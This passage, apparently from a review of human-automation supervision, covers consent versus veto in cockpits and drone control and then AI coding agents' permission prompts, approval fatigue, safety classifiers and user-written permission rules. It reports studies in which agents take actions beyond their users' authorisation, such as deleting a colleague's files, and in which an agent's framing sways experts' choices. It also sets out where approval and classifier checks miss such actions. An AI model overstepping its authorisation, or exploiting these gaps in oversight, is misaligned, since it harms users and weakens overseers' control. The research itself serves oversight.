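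Another weakness is the measure of awareness, for which operators rated how important various plant readings were. A person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and only knowing whether it is open shows that they are following events. Jamieson and Skraaning defended the measure on the grounds that it had detected differences between scenarios in another control-room experiment.

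Wickens and colleagues also point out that eight crews may be too few to show an effect, and that nobody measured performance in normal running, which is half of the predicted trade-off. The operators did rate their out-of-the-loop difficulties as greater with more automation, as predicted, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because they found no matching drop in performance. The experiment gives a reason not to assume that laboratory results apply to professional crews, but it doesn't show that the trade-off is absent in those crews. Wickens and colleagues describe the question as open.

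Other studies have not settled the dispute. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload but also reduced awareness. This roughly matches the lumberjack effect and contradicts Jamieson and Skraaning's result on awareness. Before the dispute began, *Impact of Automation* (Balfe and colleagues, 2015) tested experts on a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory findings.

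Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) simulated a nuclear emergency to compare management by consent with management by exception in an automated procedure. They expected management by exception to reduce workload. Under management by exception, people responded faster to a second task, but the results varied between measures of workload. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is a newer meta-analysis, prompted by mixed findings on drivers' workload. It covers only partly automated driving, so it cannot resolve the dispute about control rooms.

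### What follows for initiative

Onnasch and colleagues think the harms rise once a machine selects actions, which is an earlier stage of automation than taking the initiative. A machine that recommends an action and waits for approval has already selected it, although the person still decides whether to start it. When the branch-cleaning agent asks permission to delete twelve branches, the user keeps the initiative but has skipped the search that would have shown whose branches they were. If Onnasch and colleagues are right, asking for approval will not prevent this loss of awareness. An agent that listed the branches with their owners and let the user choose might keep the user better informed.

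Endsley and Kaber's results suggest similar caution about approving work in batches. Students in their experiment got more done when they lined up tasks for the computer, but were slower to recover when it failed. A user who approves a long plan for an agent might also stop following the current step. This is a reasonable hypothesis to test, but eliminating boxes in a ten-minute trial is very different from supervising a software project.

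The automation in these experiments also typically failed by stopping, which left the person to do its job by hand. An agent that has misunderstood a request may keep working, so the user first has to notice the mistake and then repair the damage. How quickly someone can resume a task by hand is weak evidence of how well they would notice or repair such a mistake.

Short trials cannot test Bainbridge's claim that skills fade over time, and they do not let people learn when a machine is likely to fail. Loft, an experimental psychologist, said that participants in this field's experiments, including his own, typically meet a fixed number of randomly timed failures. In aviation and defence, he had seen operators learn which circumstances made their automation unreliable and use this to predict when they would need to intervene. Experiments with random failures may therefore underestimate how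 well experienced users anticipate them.

Most of these comparisons also changed several things at once. Moving between Endsley and Kaber's levels could change who generated the options, who chose between them and who carried out the choice, so a difference in the results cannot show the effect of initiative alone. Isolating that effect requires keeping the machine's proposal the same and varying only whether the machine waits for approval or goes ahead unless someone objects. Schreck and colleagues did something close to this.

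## Experiments on consent, veto and who sets the level

Management by exception began as advice for running factories. In 1911 the engineer Frederick Taylor recommended that managers read only condensed reports in which an assistant had marked the unusually good and bad results. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), describe how researchers in the 1970s applied the idea to machines, with a computer taking the assistant's place and alerting the supervisor only when something did not go to plan.

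In 1991 Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, described a range of arrangements between manual flight and full automation. Among these, management by consent keeps the pilot more involved than management by exception. Billings argued that pilots have to be involved in an operation to stay in command of it, and that they can't be involved unless they are informed. By that reasoning, consent seems safer. But Sarter and Woods doubted that every action should wait for consent, because people delegate work to save effort.

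In Olson and Sarter's survey *Automation management strategies*, 206 airline pilots gave their views on consent, exception and full automation. The pilots generally had a strong preference for being asked for consent, and the main reason they gave was control. Their preference shifted towards exception when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or were doing a less critical task. It makes sense to let a machine go ahead with less critical tasks, where a missed objection would do little harm. Letting it go ahead because the pilot is busy is riskier, since a pilot with no time to approve an action may also have no time to notice that it needs stopping.

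In the same survey, 78.2 per cent of the pilots said that automation had surprised them, and many found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) cites a study of pilots in computerised cockpits. More than 75 per cent of the problems they reported with overriding the automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking over by hand. Pilots who object to what the automation is doing often want it to do something else, and they can't achieve that by switching it off.

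### Approving without noticing

Pilots may prefer a system that requires their consent but not be good at using it. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) describes an experiment with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, which the automation carried out only with the pilot's consent. Every descent contained a conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

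Some were goal conflicts, in which the instruction itself contained incompatible goals. Others were implementation conflicts, in which the automation was going to carry out the instruction inappropriately. Olson and Sarter (1999) thought this distinction might matter because pilots in their survey had described both kinds, and earlier research had not compared them.

The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

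Olson gives an example of automation doing more than a pilot expects. A controller moves an aircraft from one runway to the parallel one, and the pilot enters the new runway in the flight computer. Some computers then delete all the altitude limits stored for the descent, because a runway change often means landing from the opposite direction. But when the new runway is parallel, the controller still expects the aircraft to keep to those limits. The pilot sees that the new runway has been entered and has no reason to look for a deletion.

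People who check only for the changes they expect notice a missing change more easily than an extra one. Someone who approves an AI agent's command could make the same mistake by checking only that it does what they asked.

Pilots can look in the right place and still miss an error. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the computer page with the information they needed failed to detect an error. The page was full of numbers that looked alike.

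Saving pilots some typing can also make their consent less informed, because they no longer have to read a value to enter it. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, one system loaded controllers' messages directly into the flight computer and autopilot. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice when a message told them to "descend" to an altitude above the one they were at. When the aircraft then climbed, some reacted late or tried to diagnose a fault in an autopilot that was working correctly.

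Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control missed more conflicts, as did pilots with low trust in the automation. The second result is more surprising, since distrustful pilots might be expected to check more carefully. They may use the automation less and therefore be worse at predicting it, but an association like this can't establish the reason.

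Every descent contained a conflict, so the results can't show how often pilots approve a bad proposal on an ordinary flight. Olson and Sarter also studied only consent, so the pilots might have done as badly, or worse, with a veto. The experiment does show that experienced professionals who know they have the right to refuse can still approve actions they would not want.

Some proposals are too complex to check in the time available. Olson mentions a flight-planning aid that did not account for where a storm was heading. Pilots often followed its risky suggestions. They had full authority to reject a route, but judging it properly would have meant doing much of the planning themselves.

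### Thirty seconds to object

Direct comparisons of consent and exception have given mixed results. Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* summarises two studies by Ruff and colleagues in which one person supervised up to four simulated drones. Consent gave the best performance and situation awareness in the first study but made no difference in the second.

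Cummings and Mitchell then tested a veto with a time limit, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Twelve students and military personnel each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each used one of four versions of a decision aid, with three people per version.

| Version | Older level | What the computer did | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Listed targets and times in a table | Operator |
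| Passive | 2 | Showed the same information as a coloured timeline | Operator |
| Active | 4 | Added warnings of busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule | Operator |
| Super-active | 6 | Showed the timeline and carried out each attack unless vetoed | Computer |

In the super-active version, a box appeared beside a drone's timeline up to 30 seconds before the drone armed or fired. If the operator did nothing, the drone went ahead, provided it was at its assigned target, already armed and within its time window. These rules did not account for target cancellations, which commanders sometimes sent to the operator by text message. The operator then had to remember the message when the box appeared and veto the action.

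Operators destroyed eight targets by mistake across all four versions. Each operator had two sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13, and seven of the eight errors came in the busier session. Operators with the veto made more of these errors than those with the passive or active version. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that operators with the veto were content to let the computer fire and did not check its actions against the latest orders, a tendency known as automation bias.

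The evidence for this is weak. Operators using the manual version made more errors than those using the passive or active version, and silent consent cannot explain those errors because manual operators had to fire every weapon themselves. The differences between versions were also not statistically significant. With three people in each group, one careless operator could have produced them.

Operators with the veto seemed to understand best what was happening, probably because they had less to do, but they were no better than the others at predicting what would happen next. A veto depends on such predictions, because the operator has to object before the automation acts.

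The active version did worst in the busy sessions. It highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once, and operators responded by asking to postpone attacks, which gave them more work. Under pressure, they treated a busy period 15 minutes away as just as certain as one in the next five minutes. Cummings and Mitchell compare this version to management by consent, but the computer advised on the schedule and the operator still fired by hand. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence against asking for approval of an action.

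Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable for firing weapons but acceptable for lower-risk work such as reconnaissance. Even without firm data, this follows from the fact that the system acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. The experiment kept the time limit for a veto at 30 seconds, so it cannot show whether a longer limit would have prevented mistakes.

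### Deciding when to step in

A veto box shows the operator which action to consider, but in looser forms of management by exception, the supervisor also has to find the problem. Dekker and Woods studied this using a proposed air traffic control system in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when there was a problem.

Four controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher gathered around a mock radar display. In the scenario, two streams of traffic were crossing, and one aircraft had lost its radio and altitude reporting just after its crew reported starting a climb. Nobody knew how high it was or where it would try to land.

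One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft immediately, but another predicted "a mad scramble". The group considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, but a controller objected that this would be a distraction during an emergency. Controlling only the nearest aircraft would have left pilots following different rules in the same airspace, and might have brought the aircraft closer together. Eventually the group asked whether they had to do anything, since the other pilots might have a better view of the silent aircraft on their own collision displays.

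Dekker and Woods call the controllers' position a double bind. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify it and has to restrict many aircraft, because it isn't clear which ones are in danger. Waiting makes the danger clearer but leaves less time to deal with it. Experience may not help much, because a controller who steps in early never learns whether it was necessary. That controller may then wait longer next time, until a close call encourages early action again.

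A computer that raises an alarm at a fixed limit does not remove the problem, because someone has to choose the limit. If the limit is low, the alarm goes off before anything is clearly wrong, and if it is high, the person takes over when the situation is already getting worse.

The group had no time limit and worked with a static display, so the study shows how controllers reason about stepping in rather than how well they would do it. Pilots also controlled the aircraft, and they can explain themselves better than most machines can. But supervisors of automated steel plants in the 1970s had a similar difficulty. According to a 1976 report that Dekker and Woods cite, they could not easily see what the automation was doing or tell how it would react if they stepped in, so they often let problems grow.

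### Letting the level change

The level of automation can change during a task. In adaptive automation the machine changes it, for example by taking over a task when the operator's performance drops, while in adaptable automation the person changes it.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested whether handing work back to people would keep them alert. Participants in a simulated flight did two tasks by hand while monitoring an automated engine display for failures. The adaptive groups took manual control of the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions. Afterwards, they detected more automation failures than participants whose engine task had stayed automated. The result supports Bainbridge's advice that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift,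 although the experiment tested attention over an hour and a half rather than skills over years.

Experiments comparing adaptive with adaptable automation have reached different conclusions about which is better. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System for Invoking Automation*, used a tracking task that could switch between manual and automatic control. In the adaptive experiment, the participants' brain activity triggered the switch, while in the adaptable one, participants switched it themselves. Those who did their own switching reported a higher workload, did worse on another task, which involved managing resources, and knew less about the readings on their gauges.

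In *Adaptable and Adaptive Automation for Supervisory Control of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, by Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues (2012), participants again had more work when they chose the level themselves, but they were better at detecting changes and more confident in their decisions. The extra workload is therefore more consistent than the effect on performance, which seems to depend on the task.

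Neither experiment was designed to count automation surprises, but there is good reason to expect adaptive systems to cause them. A machine that changes its own level of automation makes an indirect mode change, and a person who misses it may believe the machine is still doing a task it has just handed back.

Adaptable automation avoids that surprise, but the person has to choose the level while doing the job. This risks the clumsy automation that Wiener described. Woods and Sarter trace such clumsiness to an "escalation principle", under which trouble increases the monitoring and communication that people have to do. Inagaki therefore argues that a machine should sometimes have the authority to change the level itself. His example is an engine that fails just before an aircraft reaches the speed beyond which the crew cannot safely abandon take-off, when there may be no time to consult anyone.

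Someone still has to decide what should trigger a change in the level of automation. Dekker and Woods call adaptive automation "in a sense the mirror image" of management by exception. An air traffic controller who manages by exception has to judge when pilots can no longer cope, and an adaptive machine has to detect the same thing about its operator.

### Authorising a named plan

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, propose that people set the level of automation by giving instructions, as they would to a capable colleague. Their model is the playbook of an American football team. Each play has a name that all the players know, and calling it authorises a set of coordinated moves. The coach can call a play as it stands or change parts of it.

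A user of such a system could give the machine a goal, choose a plan for reaching it, set limits, or specify particular steps. Specifying more takes more effort but leaves less room for the machine to surprise the user. A better machine improves the available choices but doesn't remove this trade-off. Miller and Parasuraman want users to be able to choose the balance for each task, because no fixed level will suit every situation.

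Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple version, called Playbook, in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants directed up to eight robots by setting points for them to move to, calling automated plays, or both. Participants who could use both methods generally succeeded more often and finished sooner than those restricted to one. A game has clear rules and a small set of useful moves, so it suits automated plays better than most work would.

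A named plan could specify more than an ordinary approval does. Suppose the user of the branch-cleaning agent has a plan called "tidy local branches", which deletes branches whose work is already in the main project. The plan excludes anything on a shared server and anything changed in the past month, and it stops if more than ten branches qualify. By calling the plan, the user settles what "old branches" means before the agent starts and doesn't have to approve each deletion.

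The limits help only if the program around the agent enforces them and the user remembers what they are. A plan written for one project may be wrong for another, perhaps because colleagues there keep unfinished work in branches that look complete. Named plans also carry the same risk of inattention as batch processing.

### An autopilot that avoids danger unprompted

Designers can also let a machine act on its own to stay within a built-in limit. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews*, tested this in a flight simulator. A non-pilot worked with an automated pilot on a surveillance mission at sea, where flying over enemy ships would damage the aircraft.

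One version of the automated pilot flew from point to point along a route, and the person had to intervene to keep it away from the ships. The other avoided the ships without being told to, using a technique called a control barrier function. This assigns the aircraft a safety margin, *h*, which is zero at the edge of the forbidden area. In a common form of the method, the controller allows only those commands that satisfy

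d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. If α were 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres from the boundary could approach it at up to 100 metres per second, while at 200 metres the limit would be 20. An aircraft that starts outside the forbidden area will then stay outside it, as long as it can turn sharply enough and its information about the ships is correct.

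The version that avoided ships unprompted suffered less damage, and person and machine together performed more predictably, but missions took longer. Participants thought well of the automated pilot when it succeeded and adjusted their trust when it failed. Their situation awareness varied with the automated pilot's complexity and their own workload, so the study does not support a simple claim that more initiative by the automation leaves people less aware.

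The result shows that taking the initiative doesn't always make a machine less predictable. This machine did so for one purpose, which a person could describe in a sentence. But the study compared the machine with human intervention, not with an autopilot that proposed a turn and waited for consent, so it can't show whether asking first would have protected the aircraft equally well.

### Before, during and after

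Olson and Sarter's results suggest that a request for consent should list any effects beyond the ones the person asked for. In the runway example, the computer could display "Change runway and delete four altitude limits?" A request that mentioned only the runway would make the pilots' mistake more likely.

The controllers rejected the idea of a stream of announcements from a working machine, recognising that a good question is more useful. Dekker and Woods prefer a warning closer to "bark before bite", and would also let the supervisor ask the machine why it is having to work harder. The controllers also thought it would be easier to tell all aircraft which area to avoid than to direct each one, so a supervisor may be able to step in quickly by adding a limit without rewriting the plan.

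None of these experiments isolated the effect of a report after the action, so the case for relying on one rests mostly on reasoning. A report is suitable when the person can reverse the action, or when the action is a turn away from danger that can't wait for an answer. It could also record why the machine acted and how close the danger was, which Dekker and Woods' controllers would need to know to judge whether stepping in early had been worthwhile.

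## How well people approve AI agents' actions

The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study flew only eight descents each and still often approved instructions they should have refused. The user of a programming agent may have to answer dozens or even hundreds of permission prompts a day. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of these prompts, and in August it reported 97 per cent.

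A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97. The worry is approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize actions less when they have to approve many of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. If so, a program that treats ten approvals in a row as a preference may be wrong about what its user wants.

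Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Five per cent allowed every command. Another 43 per cent had a rule such as one allowing any Python program, which is nearly as permissive because a program can do almost anything a command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The 97 per cent therefore covers only the prompts that people had not already switched off.

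### One dangerous command per session

To measure how carefully people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that everyone should refuse. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

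The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6 per cent). The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier each caught a command that the other let through, and the remaining numbers in this table come from subtracting these figures.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
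| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15 per cent of those it blocked. The commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

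Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. This fits approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare people who saw it early with different people who saw it late. If the late group included more people who clicked through quickly, the comparison exaggerates the effect of fatigue.

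Fatigue can't explain most of the misses either, because testers approved about five out of every six dangerous commands even early in a session. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts might have raised the detection rate to only 17 per cent.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, and people with nothing to lose may approve actions more readily. But developers who have seen the same project's prompts for months may find them even more routine. A developer would also know things a tester could not, such as which database holds real customers' records.

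Anthropic built the classifier, commissioned the comparison and had a commercial interest in the result. The test also used obviously destructive commands, on which a classifier designed to block destructive actions should do well. A classifier can also raise its catch rate by blocking actions indiscriminately, but that is unlikely to explain this result. In Anthropic's March test, an earlier version blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is so large that these limits probably don't explain all of it, but they do make 89 per cent a poor guide to less obvious cases.

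### Clear danger and unclear permission

Anthropic's March test included 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier let 17 per cent of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project), and the classifier could treat this as consent to overwrite the project's history, which the user never mentioned.

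In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in three products. They gave each agent 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up branches. Each task had a list of what the agent was allowed to change, hidden from both the agent and its automatic check. The researchers used this list to label every proposed action as authorised or out of scope.

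| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

On these tasks, the checks were no more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorised one, within sampling error. Claude Code's figures differ greatly from 89 per cent because the tasks tested something else. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files they were. One agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and its check approved the command, which was not alarming in itself.

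For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule they broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and reran the checks on the same actions. With the original requests, Claude Code's check this time approved 16 of the 24 out-of-scope actions, which shows how much its verdicts varied between runs. With the limits stated, it approved two, and it blocked 2 per cent of authorised actions instead of 42 per cent.

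The researchers took the added sentences from the same lists they used to label the actions, so this is close to the best result that clearer instructions could achieve. The agents' own proposals also improved. When the three agents did the 128 tasks again with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

These results suggest dividing the work between people and automatic checks. In Anthropic's study, the classifier was much better than people at spotting a dangerous command. But only the user knows what they meant by "old branches" or "my experiment files". An approval prompt in the middle of the work is a poor way to find out, because it shows the user a command when the question is what their request covered.

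### The change of default

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

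These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they do not mean that 6.3 per cent of all manually approved sessions ended in serious harm. Users also chose their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier, which would make approval look worse than it is. The safety systems might also flag auto-mode sessions for different reasons, such as an attempt that the classifier then blocked, which would lower the rate of actual harm among flagged auto-mode sessions. The comparison supports the experiment's finding, but it can't show how much of the difference the classifier caused.

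On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already set something else. Enterprise customers still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November, according to Anthropic, the new default covered every plan in recent versions of Claude Code. One exception is organisations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law, whose sessions still start in manual mode.

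Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The old default at least showed users a prompt before such a change, whereas the current default relies on the classifier to classify the change as high-stakes.

### Watching instead of approving

Users had been moving away from approving each action well before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of them. People with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, usually less than a minute.

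Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: experienced users stop approving every step and watch for trouble instead. In the older terms, they move from management by consent to management by exception. That is plausible, but an agent that doesn't pause for approval also gives users more work to interrupt, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who disliked the agent may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

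The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. The most common, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17 per cent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had already received enough help. Interruptions show that users are paying some attention, but users do not interrupt the harmful actions they miss, so the interruption rate does not measure how many there are.

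*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. While 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected services.

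Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not compensate by checking the remaining requests more carefully. In 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type that the researchers tested, developers who gave more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and in none did they tend to make greater use of safeguards. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing code does not replace reviewing actions, because a command that copies a password or deletes a file may leave no trace in the code.

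In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70 per cent of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The survey relies on people's own accounts of their habits and can't show what causes them, but it suggests that warning people about past incidents would not be enough to make them read the prompts.

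### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also stop on its own. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of these cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13 per cent, and to get approval or confirmation before acting in 11 per cent.

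An agent pauses like this when it finds something unclear, whereas a permission prompt appears whenever an action falls into a certain class. The pause is therefore a better use of the user's attention, provided that the agent notices what it doesn't know. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. In the branch-cleaning case, the agent received a vague request and did not ask for clarification.

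The February figures may also be out of date on this point. Anthropic says that auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although it still asks questions when the user's instructions rely on them. Users may therefore have received fewer questions, as well as fewer permission prompts, since auto mode became the default. Most would be glad to lose the prompts, but in Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent of developers wanted the agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous, and 65 per cent wanted it to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

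### Approving plans and writing rules

Claude Code users refuse only 3 per cent of requests for single actions but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. This is the best evidence in Anthropic's usage data that people do not approve everything by reflex.

Unlike a permission prompt, a plan arrives once, when the user expects to make a decision, and describes the work in ordinary language. It also concerns choices that people tend to keep for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to judge who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each instruction from the user led to about ten actions on average. Permission prompts concern how to do the work, which users mostly leave to the agent.

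The two rejection rates measure different things, however. A user who rejects a plan often just wants changes to it, and Claude Code words that option as "No, keep planning". Nobody has planted a dangerous step in a plan to see how many people find it. A plan to "remove old branches" might also not mention that one of them belongs to a colleague.

People can also give up a decision while apparently making it. In an October 2026 trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know about the coin toss. They chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, whereas independent choices would have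 matched it about half the time.

Following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were defensible. But the analysts were experts making the kind of large choice that people face when they review a plan, and a coin toss decided most of those choices. When the researchers asked for reasons, 77 per cent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. An agent that sets out several options without favouring one may leave more of the decision to the user, though the trial did not test that.

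People can also decide in advance by writing standing rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared these rules with two other arrangements among 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were part of the assigned work. The other seven went beyond it, such as reading recent bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

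One group approved or refused every action. In another group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the person. People in the last group set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Excessive actions approved when the person was asked | Excessive actions blocked in total |
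|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Automatic review, then ask | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people used them to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 were allowed by an "allow" rule. The people who wrote rules nevertheless felt about as much in control as everyone else.

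Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. The difference between the rules group and the automatic-review group was not reliable once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Some of the excessive actions were probably welcome, since nearly everyone in every group let the agent telephone the airport to confirm a flight. Still, among people in the rules group whose rule for deletion was "ask", about 40 per cent refused to let the agent delete the timesheet. A "never" rule would have stopped the deletion for everyone who chose it, so a standing rule can protect people from their own hurried approvals only if they are willing to make it strict.

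### What the prompt shows

The people in Yan's study who were asked to approve every action stopped about 60 per cent of the excessive ones, while Anthropic's testers stopped under 14 per cent of the dangerous ones. The tasks and the people differed too much for a strict comparison, but Yan's prompts had the advantages of being few (18) and of describing each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount of money.

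Permission prompts for programming agents usually show a command and leave the user to work out what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had told the user too little. Even a short command can be hard to assess. For example, a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

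Olson and Sarter's results suggested that approval prompts should also list effects the person did not ask for, such as the altitude limits lost in a runway change. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with AI agents in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains the full invoice records. A person can see the problem only by connecting the request to the file's origin and the user's original instruction.

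Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests like this, half of which they should have refused. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
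| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of events in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The version with the fewest unsafe approvals stated directly that the agent had built the attachment from full invoice records and was about to send it to the auditor. It did not state that this broke the instructions, so people still had to judge that themselves.

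The consequence view's advantage over the plain log is uncertain. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the consequence view and 39 of 120 with the log. The 120 decisions came from 20 people, and someone who approves one unsafe request may be more likely to approve another, so these decisions provide less information than 120 decisions by different people would. After adjusting for this and for differences between the scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence view reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a small harm. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

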